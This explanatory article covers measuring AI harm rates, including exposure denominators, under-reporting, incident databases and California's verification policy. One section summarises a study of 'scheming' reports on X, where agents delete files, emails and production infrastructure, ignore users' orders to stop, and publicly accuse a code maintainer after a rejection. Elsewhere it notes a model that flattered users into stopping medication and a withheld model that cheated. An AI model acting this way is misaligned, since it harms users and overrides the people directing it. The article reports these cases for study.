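# How to check the safety record of deployed AI systems

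## What does it mean to trust AI systems on their record?

The safety record of an AI system is everything known about the harm and misbehaviour that occur in its real use, together with how much people use it. The systems in question are general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language, write text and program code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Developers test them before release. But many risks depend on the setting in which people use a system and may show only afterwards, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper on how to collect reports of AI harms. Experience in use is therefore evidence that testing cannot fully supply, and defenders and critics of the technology both appeal to it. The defenders' argument runs like this:

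1. People use AI systems on a vast scale, more than a billion of them every week.
2. Few serious harms from that use have come to light.
3. Therefore the systems are safe.

The critics' argument is its mirror image:

1. The known harms from AI systems are already many.
2. Their number grows from year to year.
3. Therefore the systems are unsafe.

Neither conclusion follows without a further premise. The defenders must assume that dangerous systems in such wide use would have caused serious harms that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and made public. That is quite plausible for some harms. If ChatGPT, with its 1.2 billion weekly users, made one user in a thousand seriously ill each week, there would be 1.2 million victims a week, too many for gaps in reporting to hide. At one user in ten million, there would be about 120 victims a week, scattered over the world, and each case would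 look much like an ordinary accident. The critics must assume that more known harms mean more danger per use, but the number would also rise if more people used the systems or more journalists looked for cases.

Both arguments are missing the same facts: what share of harms is recorded, how many times a given harm could have happened, whether the AI system caused the harm (and what people would have done without it), and whether the record comes from the system in use today.

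We also need to define "safe". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A count of past harms helps estimate the probability of common harms, but it is much less help in estimating the severity of a harm that has not happened yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes, as an extreme example, that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

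### One invented case

A pharmacy chain's website has an assistant, built on a large developer's model, that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chain's one strict rule is that the assistant must ask for a child's weight before it names a dose. In one month, parents ask it two million questions about children's doses. Those questions are the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the harm.

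In 400 of these conversations the assistant names a dose without asking for the child's weight. Each is a case of *misbehaviour*, an output or action that breaks the rules for the system, whether or not harm follows. The dose happens to suit the child in 388 of them and is too high in the other 12. Nine parents read the leaflet in the packet and stop in time. These cases are *near misses*, events that could have led to harm but did not. The other three parents give the medicine and their children fall ill. The illness is the *harm*, and each of these three cases is an *incident*, an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm.

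A fourth child falls ill even though the assistant followed its rule. The assistant asked for the child's weight in kilograms, but the father entered it in pounds, so the assistant calculated a dose for a child more than twice as heavy. This is an incident without misbehaviour, so a reviewer who searches the conversations for broken rules will not find it.

The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by the exposure:

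harm rate = 4 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2 per million questions

The rate of misbehaviour is 200 per million, a hundred times the harm rate of 2 per million. If the chain had counted all 40 million conversations that month, most of them about opening hours, the same four sick children would have given a harm rate of 0.1 per million.

Now suppose that only one of the four families mentions the assistant to a doctor, who reports the case to a public database. The *under-reporting*, the share of real harms that never reaches a given database or authority, is three quarters. The people who run the database can't know this, because the other three children look like any other children who took too much medicine. A defender of the assistant can cite one known harm in two million questions. If twice as many parents use the assistant the next month and nothing else changes, eight children fall ill and two cases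 reach the database. A critic can then say that known harms doubled within a month, even though the assistant is exactly as dangerous as before.

The pharmacy case is simpler than many real ones because everyone in it means well. Ziosi and colleagues want those who manage AI risks to consider a system's unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use, and they find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A swindler who has a chatbot write his letters is a satisfied user, and his victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

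### How many people use the systems

OpenAI's user count is the best known. At a press briefing that Bloomberg covered on 2 December 2026, the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report of that briefing, also lists OpenAI's earlier figures of 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, had already given the 1.2 billion figure on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

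The number of people using ChatGPT each week grew by half between October 2025 and the autumn of 2026. If reports of harm from ChatGPT also grew by half, the number of reports per user did not change. A rising count is evidence of greater danger only if reports grew faster than users and a change in people's willingness to report doesn't explain the difference.

Other developers report user numbers in the same range. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, but Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) gives no period for the figure. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish survey of the field, Google had earlier claimed a billion monthly users for the app, Meta claimed over a billion for its assistant in the autumn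 of 2025, and the search company Perplexity claimed more than 100 million in April 2026. TVN24 warns that these totals are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's, because OpenAI counts users by the week and its rivals count them by the month. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but missing from most weekly ones. Adding the totals together would also count many people more than once, because they use several of the products.

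App totals leave out much of the use of AI systems. The Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reported in July 2026 that Google's AI Mode, which answers queries inside its search engine, has over a billion monthly users, and that more than nine million developers a month build applications on Google's models. By the third quarter, Google's models were processing 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, for software that calls them directly, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). That was four times the rate of a year earlier. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI publishes data on what people do with ChatGPT, but the data cover only the plans for individuals, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). All these figures come from the companies themselves, which benefit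 from high numbers, and none of the news reports mentions an outside check.

### What people are using, and who can see it

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system, a large set of numbers (its weights) that turns one text into another. A *version* is one release of a model. A *chat product* such as ChatGPT is the app around the model, with its own instructions, filters and search functions. The developer can replace the model without changing the name users see.

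Developers often change the models behind a product. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for ChatGPT's free users and gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's internal tests showed about 68% fewer answers with factual errors from Sol than from the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. If that is right, a year of "ChatGPT's record" combines systems with very different error rates. Developers also choose which models enter the record. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by TVN24, it strayed from instructions too often and tended to cheat. The company's record with the public won't include Astra's behavior unless the model is released.

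The developer of a chat product runs the service, so conversations pass through its computers and it can study samples of them. But it cannot see what happens afterward, such as whether a parent who asked about a dose went on to give it.

The pharmacy's assistant reaches its model by another route, an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get text back. The model's developer processes each request and, depending on the contract, may keep and inspect it, but usually doesn't know who asked or why. The pharmacy knows its customers but may know very little about the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run it on their own machines, and then the developer sees none of that use. For such open models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest turning to the platforms that distribute or run them,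 which could at least publish counts of downloads, queries or users. They also cite a 2024 index that scored the major developers on openness. The average score for openness about the downstream impact of their models was 15%, the lowest of any area.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) describes Dots, an agent within ChatGPT that subscribers can use to look up information, prepare documents, write software and watch prices. Someone who asks for a recipe and someone who sets an agent to work for an afternoon each count as one weekly user, although the second may have set off hundreds of actions on other people's websites. The developer may have a log of those actions, but the owner of a website the agent visits may not know that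 the visitor is an agent.

### "Trust but verify"

So the developers hold much of the evidence about their own products. Policy writers have borrowed a slogan from arms control for this situation, "Trust, but verify." It is a Russian proverb (*doveryai, no proveryai*) that the writer Suzanne Massie taught to Ronald Reagan, who quoted it on 8 December 1987 when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. The treaty relied little on trust. According to Reagan's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), it provided for inspection teams living on each other's territory, and their job was to verify that the missiles were removed and destroyed.

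The phrase "trust but verify" entered California's AI policy after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. In the resulting California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues favor trusting developers because developers know their technology best. They favor verifying because companies in other industries have misled the public: tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but spread doubt about it in public, and oil companies did much the same with their climate projections. They do not ascribe such motives to AI companies. They want outsiders without commercial ties to the developer to check its safety claims and risk assessments, and a separate system to gather reports of harm from developers and users after release. The policy work after the veto led to a law known as SB 53,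 which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to putting that law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi and twelve others, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* proposes that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and that government bodies verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the safeguards work. It argues that the law should first of all produce evidence, because rules made too early may entrench the wrong measures and rules made too late may leave the public exposed. Experts outside the AI companies sometimes go on to join them.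 One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

California has since moved further towards verification. In September 2026 it adopted laws on independent audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Official recommendations followed in November that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

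Claims that a safeguard works or that a risk is low are harder to check than an inspector's count of missiles, because they concern events that may never have occurred. But the argument for trusting an AI system on its record depends on two things that someone could in principle count: how often people used the system in a way that could have hurt somebody, and how often somebody was hurt. Much of the evidence for the first is in the companies' logs. The evidence for the second is in hospitals, police files and courts, and with families who never connected the event with a chatbot.

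## How do harms get into the record, and how many are missed?

Four children fell ill in the pharmacy case, but the public database recorded only one of the illnesses. For an illness to be recorded, a parent had to notice it, link it to the assistant and tell a doctor. The doctor then had to file a report, and somebody at the database had to accept it. Harms from real AI systems can go unrecorded if any of these steps fails.

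### From the harm to the entry

Some victims never notice the harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell whether the algorithm treats people like her worse than others. Harms to a whole society may not be visible in any single person. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, index these harms, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls them perhaps the hardest entries to analyse and compare.

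Other victims notice the harm but don't link it to an AI system. A customer who followed bad advice from a shop's chat assistant may not know that an AI model wrote it, whereas a patient with a rash can read the drug's name on the packet. Doctors are also more likely to ask about medicines than about chatbots. Slow harms are especially hard to link because there may be no single message to point to. Dai and colleagues recount that in 2025 people on Reddit described severe mental crises that had built up over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

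Someone who has linked a harm to an AI system still needs a reason to report it and a place to do so. A programmer whose agent deleted a company's files may have to keep the log confidential. Developers also have reasons not to report. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, points out that companies need catalogues of accidents to make better products, but that safety data also bear on product liability. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* warns that a broad or vague duty to report can put people off reporting or flood the system with poor reports. It recommends compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for the rest. A few laws now require reports of such severe events.

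Companies' automatic monitoring fills part of the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were service faults, which should be easier for software to detect than a child's illness at home two hours after the chat ended.

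Finally, an editor has to decide what counts as one incident, so an entry may cover one victim or thousands. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when this incident began, when it ended and whether each family's case should count as a separate incident. A chatbot that makes the same mistake with thousands of users raises the same problem. The database's editors have proposed listing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

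The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people are harmed, 500 of them notice, 100 of those suspect an AI system, 20 of those tell someone who publishes the case, and an editor accepts 10 of the cases into the database. Then 99% of the harms go unrecorded, although no single step loses more than 80%. If a famous court case later makes people twice as likely to suspect an AI system, the number of recorded cases doubles to 20 even though the number of people harmed is still 1,000.

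Entries also arrive late. In the AI Incident Database, the average delay for incidents with driverless cars was 170 days, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A chart of driverless-car incidents will therefore undercount the most recent months. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), the median delay since 2021 was one day.

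### Where the entries come from

Six kinds of source make up most of the public record, and they differ in what they let in.

| Source | Where entries come from | What counts | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports, largely press articles, that anyone can submit and human editors review | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Too few minor and technical cases, too many famous ones |
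| OECD monitor | News from around the world, which software gathers and labels | Harm that has happened; possible harm counts as a "hazard" | The same pull towards news, plus labelling errors |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with labels for cause and type of harm | Every gap in the AI Incident Database |
| Lawsuits | Claims that victims or authorities file in court | A legal claim against a defendant whom the plaintiff can name | Too few small harms and anonymous culprits; claims may be false |
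| User complaints | Messages to the developer or to the firm that runs the product | Whatever a user finds worth the trouble | Mostly hidden from outsiders; annoyances may crowd out harms |
| Social media | Public posts, often with screenshots | No fixed rule | Problems that go viral; users with technical jobs; fakes |

In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents, documented by 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, the figure in the title of McGregor's talk. Reports and incidents are easy to confuse, but there are more than four times as many reports because a single dramatic crash can produce dozens of articles.

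Because the database's rule covers "alleged" harms, its editors don't have to establish that the harm occurred or that the AI system caused it. The record therefore includes some harms that never happened, in addition to missing many real ones. The AI Incident Database also includes near misses, while the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an association of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word "incident" for harm that has occurred. A case in which a parent reads the leaflet in time would be an incident in the first collection and at most a hazard in the second. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

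Lawsuits can uncover company records that the databases usually lack, because a court can order their release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* mentions suits over refused insurance claims, dangerous chatbot dialogue and price-fixing in the rental market. But a plaintiff needs a loss large enough to justify hiring a lawyer, and a confidential settlement can remove a case from public view before anyone has tested the claim.

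Public complaints can work quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including plans to stop taking their medication. They posted many examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think this fault was easier to publicize than most because it seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or shocking screenshots. If an assistant gets doses wrong for a few children with a rare disease, posts about it won't become popular.

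### A test against compulsory crash reports

California keeps a much fuller record of driverless car collisions than the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. Every company that tests these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and its mileage once a year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues treated these reports as the best approximation of the truth and asked whether the database would have led to the same conclusions.

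One study sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the number of events and its recent trend. It did this once using the database's incidents and once using California's collisions, and the two phases matched in 15.3% of months.

To judge a figure like that, statisticians ask how often the labels would agree by luck. Two doctors who each declare 90% of patients healthy at random will agree about 82% of the time, because both usually give the common answer. Cohen's *kappa* is a measure that removes this luck:

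kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. With chance agreement at 9.7%, the result for the cars is

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

So someone with only the database could hardly tell which phase California's crashes were in. Monthly numbers from the database and the state were also barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports didn't produce a significant match. A separate method for detecting lasting changes found five in the state's data, only two of which also showed up in the database.

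The test compares labels for whole months and doesn't check which individual crashes the database missed. It is also harsher than it sounds, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had collisions in every month. The labels could have matched in 39 months at most, and they matched in 13. (The paper gives 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.) The two records also cover different events. California counts minor bumps and has up to 22 collisions a month. The database never has more than four incidents a month, and it includes crashes outside California, such as the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona.

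Even so, the result is a reason to doubt trends drawn from the database. Driverless cars crash in public, in front of witnesses, and journalists have followed them closely for a decade. Bad advice in a private chat has no witnesses and no such history of press attention, so there is little reason to expect the press to track it better than it tracks crashes.

Abraham and colleagues learned more from the database by reading the reports than by counting them. They identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Two of these dates were close to shifts they had found statistically. But they knew the industry and its history, so this was a demonstration rather than a blind test.

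### Scheming reports on X

Researchers can also bypass the press and collect what users post themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, did this for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience or concealment on its own. Their filter had four stages:

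1. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that named an AI system, contained a word for misconduct or alarm, and carried an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model threw out the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. That left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
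4. Software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers checked the larger groups by hand. That left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts passed a deliberately lenient screen, and fewer than one in 200 of them later scored 5. The paper's summary calls them "transcripts", which makes them all sound like documented cases.

An incident in this study is a unique event with a score of at least 5. That score requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than an ordinary mistake. But the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor, and harm is not required, so many of the 698 incidents involved none. Most of them, 516, scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. When a maintainer rejected the change,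 the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Most of the harm was limited or reversible, such as deleted files, though one company lost its entire production infrastructure, along with two and a half years of student submissions.

To check Claude's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. This agreement is good, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error. If Claude wrongly promoted two in every thousand of the posts it scored, those errors would account for about 365 of the 895.

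Merging reports of the same event is difficult too. The researchers gave five posts about the coding service Replit an entry each. By the researchers' own descriptions, two of the five are later reports of events already on the list, and one is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of those events, the deletion of a company's database, was in the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few duplicates among 698 entries change little, but they show how much the count of "unique" events depends on judgement.

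The study's best-known figure is the rise in incidents from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether people had simply begun to post more. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen grew 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents remained significant after they allowed for both. This is decent evidence that general chatter about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole increase.

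Growth in use could still explain the rise. Several new agents and models built to act on their own came out during the period. One was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, just as the first 32 days were ending. Its name is among the search terms and it features in some of the most prominent incidents, but the first month could contain hardly any reports about it. Five times as many agent tasks in February as in October would be enough to explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede this, and also that people may have become better at documenting what they saw. One story, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails and ignored her orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. People who read it may have watched their own agents more closely and known to save a screenshot.

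The study itself then became an entry in the OECD monitor, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry draws on 15 articles, about half of them Greek, from sources that include Democratic Underground, an American political forum, and a site called End Time Headlines. Software wrote a reason for each article's label. Fourteen articles were labelled "incident" and one "hazard", on the ground that it reported no direct harm. So 698 events on X, most of them small, became one incident in the OECD monitor, and someone who counts entries would see a single harmful event in March 2026.

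### How many are missing?

According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the true number of such events is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but nobody can tell how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data. Researchers in older fields have measured how much goes unreported. For example, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects doctors reported with the number that closer investigation found. The median under-reporting was 94%, so about one reaction in 17 reached the authorities.

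Multiplying the number of reported AI incidents by 17 would be a mistake, because the estimates for drugs vary widely. The middle half of the estimates of the share of drug harms that go unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, which corresponds to a multiplier between about 6 and 50. Doctors also know which drug the patient took and have an official form to fill in. People harmed by a chatbot usually have neither advantage, which suggests that the unreported share is at least as large for AI, but that is an argument by analogy and not a measurement.

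Aviation has tried to address the reasons people don't report mistakes. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than the regulator that punishes pilots, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. As a result, the system receives near misses and candid explanations that would never appear in a newspaper. The reports can't be used to calculate how often these events happen, because nobody knows what share of pilots report them. A similar system for AI could receive a report from an engineer who saw an agent delete a customer's data but can't post the log.

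Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both of them miss. Ecologists use the method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and then see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database holds 200 cases of a certain harm, another holds 150, and 60 cases are in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all cases, then 200 is 40% of the total:

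total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

Together the databases hold 290 different cases (200 + 150 − 60), so 210 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other case to be in the other. Databases compiled from the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there were really 2,000 harms and the press covered 500 of them. One database contains 40% of the covered cases, which is 200, and the other contains 30%, which is 150. By chance they share 12% of the 500, which is 60. These are the same numbers as above, so the estimate is again 500. That is the number of cases the press covered, and it leaves out the other 1,500. The MIT tracker is an extreme case because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Every case in the tracker is therefore in both collections, and the formula returns the size of the AI Incident Database, which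 implies that no cases are missing.

The estimate can also come out too high. If editors describe the same cases so differently that 20 of the 60 matches go unnoticed, the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 40 = 750 instead of 500. A better pair of lists would identify victims through separate sources, such as hospital records and a developer's logs, and include enough detail to match the cases.

### Reports that add up

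Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about each AI system directly from the people it affects, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. People report specific experiences with one named system, whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action, such as a return to the previous version of a model. The developer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital), or an outsider (such as a government or charity) can run the scheme. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme for AI in mainstream use.

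The pharmacy example shows what the second part adds. The father who entered his child's weight in pounds has no reason to think he found a fault in the assistant. But if ten parents report an overdose and seven of them entered pounds, the pharmacy can easily see the pattern and fix the form that week, even if none of the seven understood what went wrong.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems to argue that combining reports matters more than collecting them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that resulted. VAERS, the vaccine system, is used to find side effects that turn up more often than expected. After individual doctors noticed heart inflammation in people who had received a Covid-19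 vaccine, analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

A scheme of this kind needs a rule for when a pattern is strong enough to act on. For the bank's loans, the researchers propose assuming at first that no group fares worse than the others, then testing that assumption again as reports come in. The test raises an alarm once one group has sent more reports than chance could plausibly explain, with a fixed limit on the probability of a false alarm. But a group may also send more reports because its members are more willing to complain, so the researchers have to assume some limit on how much that willingness varies between groups.

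The proposal would still miss some harms for the same reasons as before, since people have to notice a harm and know that the scheme exists before they can report it. An organised crowd can also flood the scheme with false reports. A developer that runs its own scheme can ignore the results or keep them secret, while an independent scheme can run out of money, as outside projects often do. Even complete reports don't give a harm rate unless we also know how much the system was used.

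## What should the number of harms be divided by?

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI models, takes the rise as a sign that developers release AI systems faster than anyone can assure their safety. The count grew 2.4-fold in two years, but ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 70%.

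That division doesn't show that AI became safer either. The Index counts incidents with many kinds of AI system, including driverless cars, and the number of people who use ChatGPT doesn't affect how often those cars hit cyclists. A harm rate is meaningful only if the harms and the exposure come from the same systems, people and period.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

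recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

The count therefore doubles if any one of the three doubles. It can also double while the system improves, for example if use triples and the harm rate falls by a third.

Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these explanations call for different responses, but a reader can't tell from the count alone which one applies. Better detection can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

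### Why miles work for driverless cars

A driverless car can crash on any mile it drives, the car records its own mileage, and a mile is the same length for every company. Regulators also require companies to report crashes. Santoro therefore considers driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist.

The American road safety regulator recorded 537 crashes of driverless cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, almost twice as many. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate therefore fell:

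2024: 537 ÷ 57 = 9.4 crashes per million miles

2025: 1,021 ÷ 187 = 5.5 crashes per million miles

Even here, part of the denominator is an estimate. The industry association's mileage totals stop in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues extended them with figures from Waymo, the largest operator. To do that, they averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. With 49%, the 2025 rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with 68% it is about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so either estimate shows an improvement, but its size is quite uncertain.

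### Users, conversations, messages, tasks or decisions

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the mile. Several units are possible, and each suits some harms better than others.

| Denominator | Suits | Can mislead because |
|---|---|---|
| Users per week | Harms that build up in one person over time | Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who chats every night |
| Conversations | Bad advice on a single matter | A conversation can have two messages or two thousand |
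| Messages | Single forbidden answers | Many harmless messages dilute a few harmful ones |
| Agent tasks | Deleted files, unwanted purchases | A task can involve five actions or five hundred |
| Decisions | Loans, hiring, medical treatment | Often nobody records whether an AI system shaped the decision |

The choice of denominator can change a measured harm rate more than an improvement to the system would. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In three conversations, a user mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and the safeguards didn't respond. Those three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations, but 0.38% of those that a language model had flagged as possibly about suicide or self-harm, a rate 25 times as high. The second figure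 is more useful to someone who wants to know how Ash treats people at risk, because it leaves out chats about things like exam nerves, where there was no risk for the safeguards to detect.

With agents, harms per action can fall while harms per task rise. Suppose last year's agent took 20 actions per task and wrongly deleted a file once in 10,000 actions, or once in 500 tasks. This year's agent takes on longer tasks, with 200 actions each, and wrongly deletes a file once in 50,000 actions, or once in 250 tasks. Its error rate is five times lower per action but twice as high per task. A customer who hands over whole tasks cares about the per-task rate, while an engineer who wants to know whether the new model is less error-prone needs the per-action rate.

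For decisions, the main difficulty is record-keeping. According to Santoro, 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. For hospitals, he sees three possible denominators: every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient visit during which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no doctor sees, and counting visits gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. Counting decisions seems best, but most patient records don't show which decisions involved AI.

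When nobody records the exposure, researchers use a substitute measure. Abraham and colleagues estimate the use of deepfake tools from stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like. Stars indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how many fake videos people made with it.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI publishes more of the relevant figures than any other AI company. It reports its number of weekly users, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* describes downloadable data on shares of messages, such as the share from users aged 35 and over. The company has also estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

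Anthropic has used conversations as its unit, as in a study that randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in April 2025. Anthropic's number of users is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites only estimates, which range from 18 to 30 million. Google gives user totals for its Gemini app and the number of tokens its models process, and Meta has given a monthly user total for its assistant. Tokens are a poor denominator for most harms, because one long computer program can use as many tokens as hundreds of questions about a rash.

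These units can't be converted into one another without more information. To convert OpenAI's weekly users into conversations, we would need to know how many conversations the average user has in a week. To compare the result with Anthropic's sample, we would also need to know that both companies use the same rule for where one conversation ends and the next begins.

### A framework for rates without perfect data

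Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for working with such partial data. It asks only whether harm per exposure rose or fell between two periods. The analyst starts with a *monitoring question* in four parts, abbreviated as SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** what the analyst counts
- **Timeframe:** the period of the count

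For the pharmacy's assistant, the analyst could ask how many of the conversations in which parents (subject) ask for a child's dose (opportunity) lead to the child falling ill (risk event) per month (timeframe). Writing the question this way fixes the denominator before the analyst sees the result, so it can't later be switched to all 40 million conversations without anyone noticing.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for both periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

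1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys, user counts and web traffic.
3. A range from experts, if no public numbers support even a rough estimate.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

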